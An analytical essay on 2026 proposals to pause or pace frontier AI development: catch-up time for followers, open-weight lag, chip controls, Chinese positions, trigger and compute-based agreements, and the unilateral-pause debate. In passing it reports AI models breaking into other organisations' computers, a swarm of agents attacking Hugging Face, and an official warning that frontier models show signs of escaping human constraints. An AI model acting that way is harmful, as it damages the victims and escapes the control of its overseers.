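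OpenAI's behaviour was mixed. On the day its president signed the Accord, the company launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. The *New York Times* reported the same day that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings several months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which would not in itself delay research. Basu writes that the company was reportedly also trying to raise at least $30 billion privately.

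There was no sign that the frontier as a whole had slowed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessment came too soon after the September essay to measure any effect of pacing, but it shows how much acceleration a slowdown would have to offset. Amodei had warned in September that even with pacing, progress would "still seem fast".

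### Why 2026 is a weak test

No leading company stopped, so nobody found out how the others would respond if one did. The largest sacrifice was Anthropic's delay of one training run. By early December, its rivals had known about the delay for less than a week, so OpenAI or Google DeepMind would hardly have had time to decide whether to delay a run of its own.

The year also provides little evidence about whether the leaders meant what they said. Hassabis and Amodei had called for everyone to slow down together. Others didn't slow down, so continuing was consistent with what they had said, but a company that never intended to stop would also have continued. *Racing to Ruin* describes firms that race to disaster because they can't tell whether a rival is waiting for them to stop or will never stop. After a year of essays and signatures, the companies still had little hard evidence about which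 kind of rival they faced.

Researchers with long timelines were even further from facing a real choice. Amodei addressed his proposals to frontier developers and governments, and the Accord covers companies that train and deploy frontier models. Nobody asked the laboratory director to give up anything. LeCun's public refusal is informative because he gave his reasons, but the proposal he refused, as it stood at the end of November, would probably not have restricted a young company working on world models.

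A leading company could run a much better test by halting all training of more capable models for a fixed period, say three months, while its evaluators monitored the halt. Competitors' training runs, job offers and release dates during those months would show whether they followed, waited or tried to take its place. The test would be more informative if researchers at each company and at a sample of universities first recorded when they expected advanced AI and how dangerous they thought it would be.

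## How far those who carry on could get

How much a refusal to join the pause matters depends largely on how long those who refuse would take to catch up. If the four groups that keep working need twenty years to reach the level at which the other six stopped, the pause gains about twenty years whatever the four believe, but if they need only six months, it gains very little.

### What sets catch-up time

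A developer is six months behind if its best model matches what the leader had six months ago. If the leader stops, catching up could take less than six months because copying a result is usually easier than finding it, or more because much of the developer's progress came from the leader's discoveries, and the leader will make no new ones.

Computing power limits how fast a follower can train models and test ideas. A follower also needs money for chips and salaries, and some of that money would come from customers whom the six groups no longer served well. Followers can learn methods from engineers who change employers and from published papers, which anyone can read.

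Followers can also learn directly from the leader's models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. A pause on training wouldn't necessarily end this, since the six groups could still sell access to the models they have.

Groups that carry on can skip almost all the work of training a model by downloading an open-weight one. The laboratory director can't afford to train a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, but she can download it. She would find it hard to improve on it much with a university's computers.

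### A leader that stops and a follower that doesn't

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Capability runs from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan calls the time between these points the takeoff period and assumes it would take the leader 18 months at full speed.

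The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G, the monthly share is δ (delta) and the follower's own research adds a each month, its speed is a + δG. When the leader halts, the follower catches up after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. For example, suppose the gap is 6 units and the follower starts out covering 1 unit a month, of which 0.8 comes from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. It closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months, but needs another six to close the rest because there is less and less left to copy. With nothing to copy, it would need 30 months.

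This simple version leaves out growth in computing power and the help that AI gives researchers. Gan's full model includes both, and its follower also takes 12 months. A leader that pauses alone can therefore wait about a year before the follower overtakes it. A limited unilateral pause that ends if nobody follows, like the one Irving (2026) proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, could fit within that year, but the many years of slower development that Lifland and his colleagues want could not.

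However, the 12 months is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, along with the six-month lag. Gan chose the model's other numbers to match, then used it to estimate how much the follower must be learning from the leader for both figures to be right. At the start, that is 81% of the follower's progress. The follower's own research achieves only what 1.7% of the leader's computing power would. By Gan's formulas, the same follower would need about 20 months if it could learn nothing from the leader.

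To keep its lead, the leader is much safer slowing down than stopping. In Gan's model, the follower never overtakes a leader that keeps about 0.9% of its computing power on capability research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping that share at 15% from January 2027. They estimate this would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by about a year. Under Gan's assumptions, the leader could follow their plan and stay ahead, but it would have less time before being overtaken if it later had to stop.

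### Why the time shrinks

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but Gan assumes that they keep installing chips, with computing power doubling every six months. Because extra chips bring diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only once a year. A follower that secretly restarts two years into the pause has the same gap to close as when the pause began, but four times the research capacity.

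The months it would need depend on when it restarts and how strong it is:

| When the follower secretly restarts | Gan's main follower | A follower with the leader's computing power that learns nothing from the leader |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12.0 | 4.4 |
| After 12 months | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| After 24 months | 5.7 | 1.2 |

An inspector who discovers a restart ten months after it happens would be in time if the restart came at the beginning of the pause, but too late if it came a year in. The country that kept its promise therefore needs faster warnings as the pause goes on, and faster warnings cost more.

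Gan puts invented values on the outcomes to see when this cost becomes too high. For each country, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 before the cost of monitoring, a race is worth 1, and a secret advance that the other side misses is worth 3.2. A country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%. With these values, monitoring is no longer worth its cost once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. The agreement could last at least 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries wouldn't sign it if monitoring cost twice as much.

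These dates depend heavily on how likely a race is to end in catastrophe. Gan's model of the takeoff period puts the chance at 80%, while the invented values assume 40%. With the higher figure, each country would at first rather let the other cheat than join a race, so a threat to restart isn't credible, and the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In a version where a race carries a 28% risk, a pause brings so little benefit that the countries would stop paying for monitoring almost at once. If computing power keeps growing, the conclusion that catch-up time shrinks is much more robust than any particular expiry date.

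Doubling the takeoff period from 18 to 36 months hardly changes the clock. Catch-up time still falls from 12 months to 5.8 after two years, and the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 19.1. This is partly because Gan keeps the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time as assumptions. What changes is how much safety a pause buys:

| Chance of catastrophe | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
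|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| The leader alone pauses for as long as it can | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

A pause of a given length covers less of a slower takeoff, so more of the danger remains afterwards. In the slower case, the leader's best time to start pausing alone is almost 15 months into the takeoff.

A long takeoff is different from a long timeline. Gan's model starts when AI can already automate machine-learning engineering, which the director might not expect for decades. It therefore describes what a determined follower could do if the leaders stopped at the beginning of the most dangerous period, but not how far the director would get if everyone else stopped today.

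### Beyond the point where the leader stopped

A follower that catches up with a halted leader has nobody left to copy, and at equal capability its own research is only about an eighth as fast as the leader's at full speed. If the leader never restarted, Gan's equations imply that the follower would need another 36 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It would get there four years after the leader stopped, whereas the leader would have taken 18 months, so the pause would delay such AI by two and a half years.

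The four groups could also grow stronger by hiring engineers and taking over customers. If this gave the follower four times as much computing power for research from the start, it would catch up in under nine months and finish in about three years instead of four. The pause would then gain about 19 months.

In the model, a leader that is overtaken can also regain the lead. If the leader waits 36 months while the follower carries on, the follower passes it after 12. But the leader keeps adding chips during the wait and needs only 3.6 months to finish once it restarts, so it still finishes first. Gan's invented values for a secret advance rest on the assumption that even a temporary lead is decisive, perhaps because a country could use it against the other before either had finished. If only the final milestone mattered, the leader would have much less reason to fear a slow follower.

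### The gap in late 2026

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best model the public could buy, by the measure in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Since 2024, most of the major releases that Raschka lists were two to six months behind when their weights came out.

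The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI's index put Kimi K3.1 Pro about six months behind, according to a reply to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete, and estimated in September that open models lagged by about 4.4 months. One reason the estimates differ is that every benchmark is tied to a particular period, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. A test written for last year's models may be too easy to separate this year's.

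The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day until Raschka measured it again. It will keep growing until someone releases a better open model, even if Moonshot has one nearly ready.

None of these comparisons includes models that companies use only internally. If Anthropic or OpenAI has had a stronger model for several months, the true gap is that much larger. If a pause stopped only the release of new models, the gap between released models would shrink while the true gap kept growing.

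If the two-to-one ratio in Gan's example holds, a developer three to six months behind could need six months to a year to catch up. Abu Baker concludes that American companies could slow down for, say, a month without losing the lead to China, so the first stage of a slowdown would need agreement only among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That seems right for so short a period, and it undermines the claim that even a brief pause would give someone else the lead.

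### Chip controls and borrowed answers

In November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. At about the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* says that Chinese developers had long relied on both those chips and distillation. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises Reuters' sources, says that the Chinese company Z.AI had planned to release its next model, GLM-5.5, in November but may now have to wait until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

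Moonshot may be more exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. It usually releases a major model every six months. If it loses all overseas computing, it expects each release to take a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Even if each new model were still only 64 days behind at release, Moonshot's lag just before the next release would then rise from about eight months to fourteen.

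Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. By contrast, Zhou Li argued in a September essay that the gap between China and the United States was still narrowing, citing strong results from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI. The essay came out before the November restrictions, so both writers could have been right at the time. By early December the restrictions were too new to have affected many models, and the forecasts of delay came mostly from unnamed people at the companies.

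Gan's model suggests that protecting ideas slows a follower more than restricting chips does. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, whereas halving the diffusion of ideas lengthens it to 14.9. This follows from the assumption that the follower learns most of what it knows from the leader. Chips would matter more for a company that did most of its own research.

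Either way, the gain is a few months. Controls like these could make a short unilateral pause safer, but they can't extend a six-month lead to the decades that someone with a long timeline expects advanced AI to take.

### What Chinese sources say about timing

China is the most important case because its developers are close enough to catch up within a year or so. American politicians often assume that China is racing towards advanced AI. But a country could also carry on because it thinks advanced AI is distant and wants better factories and hospitals in the meantime. The two motives call for different responses.

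Official texts describe the danger without giving a date. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, published in November 2026 in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Party sees advanced AI as science fiction. But the warning takes up only one sentence, after longer passages on deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons, and it is consistent with both short and long timelines.

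The essay doesn't propose a pause. In a part that *Qiushi* also published separately, Qing Yuan wants governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, set red lines and keep AI under human control. Qing Yuan also wants countries that distrust each other to start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. In another *Qiushi* extract, Qing Yuan blames the lack of trust on unilateral export controls and exclusive clubs of countries. An American proposal that combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls would therefore be hard for its readers to accept, however frightened they were.

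Zhou Li's essay is closer to the view that AI is an ordinary, if very important, technology. It describes AI as first of all a tool made by people, and as a way to raise productivity in areas such as factory quality control and customer service. It also says that China gives equal weight to development and governance. For someone who holds this view, most of AI's value lies in ordinary benefits.

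Company founders have been more willing to talk about dates. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that AGI might take two, five or ten years but would come in our lifetime. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and said the company's ultimate goal was superintelligence. Both remarks are old for this field, and founders in any country have reasons to sound ambitious. But nobody who talks this way is continuing because they think advanced AI is far away.

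China's industrial policy suggests the opposite. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for AI use by people and companies, with smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government could set the same targets whether it expected advanced AI in 2028 or never. Beijing may also have no single view, with ministries interested mainly in productivity while some of the companies they regulate aim for superintelligence.

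### China's response to the slowdown calls

In September, Chinese officials rejected the American calls for a slowdown, but they did not argue that advanced AI was far away. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI (Collins, 2026, *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*). Beijing also said the calls came from a Cold War playbook.

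China had little reason to welcome the proposal. Amodei's essay presented a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world, so the ministry was responding to a plan that would slow everyone down while keeping China behind. Even a government terrified of AI might have rejected it. President Trump cited China as a reason for refusing to slow down, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". Each government could use the other as a reason to continue without saying when it expected advanced AI.

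Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Both governments confirmed the agreement, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

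The channel doesn't limit what either country may build. It could still, for example, keep Beijing from mistaking the event for a deliberate attack if a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face hit Chinese hospitals. It might also give the two governments a place to discuss suspected violations if they ever agreed on a pause. But it relies on each side to report what it knows, so it would be a poor way to discover a secret programme.

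### Distant, or near and valuable

The two motives for carrying on can lead to the same behaviour. Moonshot might train a larger model because it wants to build superintelligence first, or because customers will pay for a better coding assistant. Either motive could also explain its search for chips abroad.

Convincing evidence that advanced AI was two years away might make a ministry willing to stop if it had carried on for the sake of factories and took the warning in *Qiushi* seriously. A company that already expected advanced AI soon would learn nothing new from that evidence.

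If American negotiators treat a country that wants the ordinary benefits of AI as a rival, they may start a race that didn't exist, when they could have offered it a narrow agreement that left medical and industrial AI alone. They may also mistake a racing country for a sceptical one and sign an agreement that it intends to break.

How companies divide their computing power would be better evidence of motive than speeches. Larsen and Dean want AI companies to disclose this regularly and have an independent auditor check it. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers. If Chinese companies published such figures, a large share for customers would suggest that ordinary benefit was the main motive, but wouldn't prove it, since a company may serve customers to fund a later race.

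### Developers on another route

The 93-day gap is almost no help in judging a developer who isn't following the leaders. LeCun's company wants to build world models, so an observer would learn little about its progress from a test of how well language models write code. Gan's model has the same limit, because it puts every developer on one scale of capability.

A developer taking a different route to advanced AI can't copy as much from the leader. The leader's best training methods may not work for the developer's design, and there is no finished example to imitate. If the developer has a small team and few chips, its progress could look negligible for years, which makes it seem less of a threat to a pause than a Chinese company three months behind the leader.

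A project that carries on doesn't have to pass through the point where the leaders stopped. If its design worked, it might go quickly from well below the best language models to well above them. Monitors watching for large training runs could miss it, much as the physicists of 1939 didn't foresee the easier routes to a bomb.

Suppose that twenty small groups are working on different designs, and each has a 0.2% chance a year of finding one that leads to advanced AI. No single group would seem worth inspecting. But if their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds within ten years is about 33%. The 0.2% is invented, and nobody knows how to estimate the real figure, which is the main difficulty with including such groups in a pause.

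The director can say that her group is very unlikely to be the one that succeeds. But if she is right that language models are a dead end, pausing work on them doesn't address the real danger, and the relevant catch-up time is how long it takes someone who shares her view to find the missing idea.

### Whether a pause would end the investment boom

Those who carry on need funding, and a pause might cut it off. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI advances because chips steadily improve (Moore's law) and because investors keep spending more. In this view, the spending depends on momentum, and a pause that broke it would scare investors. The money would be hard to bring back, leaving only Moore's law to drive progress. wolajacy concludes that "A pause probably equals an AI winter", meaning a long period of low funding and little progress.

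wolajacy sees this prediction as a reason not to pause, because they think never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Someone who wants a long moratorium could also use it to argue for one, since it would mean that six groups could slow the other four just by frightening their investors.

Gan's equations show how much this would help. The table assumes that the leader stops for good at the start of the takeoff period, and varies only how fast the follower's computing power grows:

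| The follower's computing power doubles | Time to catch up with the leader | Time to surpass human scientists in every field |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 12 months | 4 years |
| Every year | 13 months | 6 years |
| Every two years, roughly Moore's law | 14 months | 9 years |

An investment slump would do little to keep the follower from reaching the level at which the leader stopped, because the follower gets there mostly by copying. It would have a large effect on progress beyond that level. If both countries agreed to pause, a slump would also make catch-up time shrink more slowly, since that time shrinks only because both keep adding chips.

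The prediction is uncertain. wolajacy cites the market reaction to the recent crisis over Nvidia's Jensen Huang as evidence that investors frighten easily, but a fall in share prices is much less severe than a collapse in funding that lasts for years. AI companies also sell products that people already use, and a pause on training wouldn't stop those sales. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capability research from 64% to 19% of its computing power and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%, which could increase revenue in the short run.

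Investors might also move their money instead of withdrawing it. If only the six groups stopped, the other four would be the obvious place to put it, and the pause would speed them up. A binding order that covered all ten would prevent this within the country, though some of the money could go abroad.

The worst case for the leader is a slump that affects only its own side. A government can keep funding chips when private investors won't, so Chinese computing power might keep growing after American investment had collapsed. In Gan's example, a leader that waits 36 months still finishes first, at about month 40, because it adds chips while it waits. If it added none and then resumed its old rate of growth, it would need the full 18 months after restarting and finish at month 54, six months after the follower.

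## Whether an agreement can hold among people who disagree about timing

A leading developer could pause alone for a few months, perhaps a year. A longer pause needs the cooperation of people who will probably still think advanced AI is decades away. An agreement could avoid the dispute over timing by leaving out dates. Its limits might take effect when an AI passes a test or a rival reaches a milestone, or they might apply to everyone from the start.

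### Waiting for a trigger

Suppose the ten groups sign a five-year contract to stop as soon as any AI passes an agreed test for advanced AI. The laboratory director, whose 50% date is thirty years away, gives this a 2.3% chance each year. If she would lose all her ordinary benefit in every year after the test, she expects to lose about 0.22 years' worth over the contract. A developer whose 50% date is five years away expects to lose about 1.1 years' worth. They can sign the same contract even though each thinks the other is wrong about the date. The director expects to lose little by signing because she doubts the contract will ever affect her.

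This contract would come too late to be much use, since an AI that passes the test may already be dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for governments to act before anyone trains such a system. Once one exists, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones.

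An earlier trigger covers more ordinary research. If the director expects work on speech models and robot arms to reach it in two years, she would lose three of five years' benefit under the same contract. She would then have good reason to refuse, even though her timeline hasn't changed.

Sceptics also disagree with worried developers about what will happen on the way to advanced AI. LeCun accepts that language models are good at code and mathematics, so he might expect an AI to pass a test of programming or AI research soon, without thinking that anything dangerous was near. He could more easily accept a rule that took effect only when a robot could do what a ten-year-old can, because he cites that ability as missing. But Amodei fears swarms of hacking agents, which don't need bodies and could arrive long before a robot passes that test. A contract that used both tests and began when an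 AI passed either one would protect against the danger Amodei fears, but it could also begin when LeCun thought nothing dangerous was near, which he would object to.

Somebody also has to decide whether an AI has reached the trigger. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid contested judgements about which models to block. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities than computing power, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, makes the broader complaint that no one knows what pacing, or slowing AI down, means or how to carry it out. Leicht expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a better one now.

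### Counting computing power instead

A developer can estimate in advance how many floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps, a training run will need. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP. They chose this limit partly because they think nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous.

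Frontier developers couldn't treat that limit as distant. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. A university is much further from it. A cluster of 16 H100s, which are widely used AI chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24 FLOP. So how much a computing limit restricts developers depends mainly on the size of their machines. It would hardly affect a sceptic with a small cluster, but one with €890 million to spend, like LeCun's company, could reach it quickly.

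The same limit also weakens over time, because better methods have reduced the computing power needed for a given level of capability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Progress can also jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

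A limit on the size of training runs is harder to write if advanced AI is thirty years away. It would have to work for all that time, and by the end, better methods would let developers build far more capable systems without exceeding it. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, restrict research into better methods, or do both. A university laboratory could accept a limit on very large training runs, but restrictions on research would affect its central work.

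### OpenAI's promise to step aside

A developer can also make its conduct depend on a rival's progress. OpenAI did this in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned" and safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The company would settle the details case by case, but it gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger, as quoted by Euronews (2026).

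The clause's example trigger is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, although the clause seems to avoid that question. A better-than-even chance of success within two years puts the 50% date for AGI less than two years away. The director would put the chance that anyone succeeds in that time below 5%, so she could make the same promise and never have to keep it, even while she watched a rival finish building AGI.

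The published clause doesn't name an outside judge, so OpenAI would presumably have to estimate the rival's chance of success itself, even though much of the evidence would be inside the rival's laboratories. The rival would have a reason to exaggerate its chances, and OpenAI would have a reason to doubt the rival's claims, since accepting them would mean it had to stop competing.

It would also have to decide whether the rival was safety-conscious enough to deserve help. When Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be one to two years away, someone who believed him might have thought Anthropic was close to meeting the first condition. The people who later signed the statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" would have denied that it was safety-conscious enough.

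A close race creates another difficulty. The promise is about a project that comes close to AGI "before we do", so suppose that success means getting there first. If three companies are equally likely to be first, none has more than a one-in-three chance, even if everyone is certain that one of them will succeed within two years. The example trigger would then never apply, although this is the kind of race the Charter warns about.

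Euronews reports that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 drop its promise to step aside, and index.vn also finds no mention of it. But a history of the company's wording about AGI by the programmer Willison (2026) suggests that the old Charter was still on its website that month. OpenAI therefore seems to have stopped making the promise without openly withdrawing it, and a competitor would be unwise to rely on it.

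A post on Altman's personal blog may explain the change. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Someone who believes this has a reason not to help a single rival finish first, however careful that rival is.

Around the same time, OpenAI and Microsoft appear to have ended another arrangement that depended on AGI. Under it, according to Willison, Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved. A lot of money would therefore have depended on an event that people can't agree how to recognise.

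A pledge to stop once outside evaluators confirm that named rivals have stopped would avoid this problem, because nobody would need to estimate when any company will build AGI. The director could make such a pledge too, though she might be willing to stop if all the leading companies had stopped but not if only one had.

### A treaty without a date

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would apply to developers whatever their forecasts, and whether or not they were worried about AI. Under its definitions, governments would treat any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. An engineer who built such a model without authorisation would break the rules even if she sincerely thought it was a harmless product.

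The limits for training are:

| Computing power used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, for further training of a model that already exists | Banned |

The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto decisions. Member countries would have 120 days to gather every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites. Inspectors could watch those sites continuously, measure their power use and rerun parts of the declared work to check the declarations. If someone suspected a hidden site and both leading countries agreed, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. The agreement could exempt work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

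Countries that stayed outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. This gives a sceptical government a reason to join that has nothing to do with advanced AI. If it wants AI mainly for factories and hospitals, it can keep running existing models under inspection, but only as a member. In the decision rule, it would lose much of b by refusing to join. The coalition could also impose sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt a project by other means.

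Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, somebody else would reach the frontier in about six months, and that if China paused too, it would take perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want a pause enforced worldwide, possibly for decades. They admit that the political will doesn't exist, and propose starting with transparency and trust-building measures.

When Scher and colleagues wrote the plan in 2025, they thought governments could concentrate on training, because running existing models didn't obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. By September 2026, Amodei was saying that progress had sped up mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If he is right, governments would also need to check what companies use their models for. Scher and colleagues had warned that this would be harder and more invasive, and might become impossible.

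The change also matters for sceptics. In Astral Codex Ten's comic dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter of a pause explains that it would stop the training of new models but let people keep using current ones, so the ordinary benefits would remain large. But if customers can use current models to develop new ones, a rule that exempts all use has a loophole, and closing it would require inspecting customers who have no interest in advanced AI.

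### What the treaty asks of researchers

The draft restricts research that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or let people train it with far less computing power. It also covers training spread over many small sites and better AI chips. An international body would monitor some of this work and prohibit the rest, which members couldn't fund, teach or publish.

The director's speech models and robot arms would probably remain legal, because the draft exempts research on specific applications, but her search for the missing ideas about intelligence might not. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to allow restrictions on approaches other than machine learning, including brain-inspired ones, if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence. LeCun could similarly sell a world model for factory robots but lose the right to develop it towards human-level AI. For both of them, k in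 the decision rule would be far from zero, even though the draft describes its research restrictions as narrow.

Inspectors would have a manageable number of people to follow if advanced AI came from today's companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading ones have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would receive asylum if they needed it. The draft also suggests paying researchers who lose their jobs, as an international centre did for Soviet nuclear scientists in the 1990s. That would help the director's staff more than a threat of prison, since the long-timeline researcher's main objection to stopping is what she would lose.

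About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues accept that a small team working on an alternative approach might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. The team's leader might well think advanced AI is far away, see no danger in the work and so have no reason to report it. The draft treaty would therefore be much more effective against companies with huge data centres than against the researchers most likely to think it premature.

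Supporters of the agreement defend research bans by arguing that limits on chips would fail without them. This is persuasive if better methods keep getting more out of the same chips, but it would also let governments control what thousands of scientists may study because of a danger that many of them doubt. Scher and colleagues concede that inspectors, chip registers and lists of researchers could serve an authoritarian government. They think the present course is worse, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of fewer than ten people. A researcher who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away would be unlikely to accept that comparison, since governments would gain these powers now to guard against something that might not arrive in her lifetime.

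### Stop now or save the lead

Without a treaty, a careful company has to choose when to use any lead it has. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, started an argument about this in autumn 2026 with *Against SURA*. He used SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", to name the position that careful companies, countries and employees must stop building dangerous AI even if they expect everyone else to continue and they have no plan for what happens then.

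Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. But he thinks it probably won't happen, and that many of the good outcomes come from Plan C, his name for everything else. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Alexander's case as a warning that some ways of promoting Plan A make Plan C less likely to work, because careful people who leave now won't be in charge later.

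In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) describes Plan C. Companies that take the risks seriously widen their lead over those that don't. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause, put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

Much depends on how long that last pause could be. Amodei wrote in a November essay, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. CA23's *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month for such a pause. If one company paused alone, Plan C might therefore allow a few weeks of safety work. If all the leading American companies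 joined, it might allow most of a year, so the plan also needs an agreement, though a smaller and later one. In a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander ranked a pause among the most careful companies second to a mutual pause by everyone, and accepted that the companies might fail to agree on it.

Scher and colleagues had already objected to planning a short, late pause in which AI does much of the safety research. They argue that the first systems able to help may not solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones may be too dangerous to use. They also doubt that anyone can tell when to stop, and expect chips and secret facilities to spread in the meantime. In Alexander's favour, a late pause would let researchers study a nearly dangerous system. This is also why Bostrom would pause late and why Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been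 premature.

Vitalik's moral objection also has a practical side. He reminds Alexander of a distinction Alexander once drew between methods such as honest debate, which favour whoever is right, and methods such as force, which work equally well for anyone. A race is the second kind, because every company can call itself the careful one. If two companies speed up by the same amount to widen their lead, neither gains on the other and dangerous AI arrives sooner.

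He describes two schools of thought that differ on timing. People who expect AI to be as important as the industrial revolution, but not to replace everything humans do for now, want to share it with everyone. People who think superintelligence may be less than three years away are more likely to ask why anyone is still building it. A company that races ahead and then chooses when to release its system would alarm both, for different reasons. The first school would see a small group in one country deciding who benefits, and might work harder on open-weight models. Plan C could therefore produce more of the competitors it is meant to outrun.

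Irving thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, one frontier developer halts its large training runs and possibly its small-scale capabilities research. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, moves staff to safety work and products instead of dismissing them, and invites other companies to help improve the definition. If no other company follows, it starts training again.

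Keeping the staff busy solves part of the problem in the ten-group example. Engineers who stay employed can't take their knowledge to the four groups that carry on, and a company that keeps improving its products keeps more of its customers, so the ordinary benefit b of those four groups would rise by less. The difficulty is deciding who has to follow. The pause would end at once if a single university laboratory like the director's could end it by continuing to work. If it depended only on the three or four closest rivals, it could continue without her, though not for as long as a sceptic expects advanced AI to take.

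Irving also argues that a conditional promise isn't always easier to get than a pause. A company that promises to stop if others do must later judge whether they have stopped, based on ambiguous evidence about their motives and secret work. Irving doesn't expect companies to act on such evidence. Stopping first requires a greater sacrifice, but it is simpler and visible to rivals.

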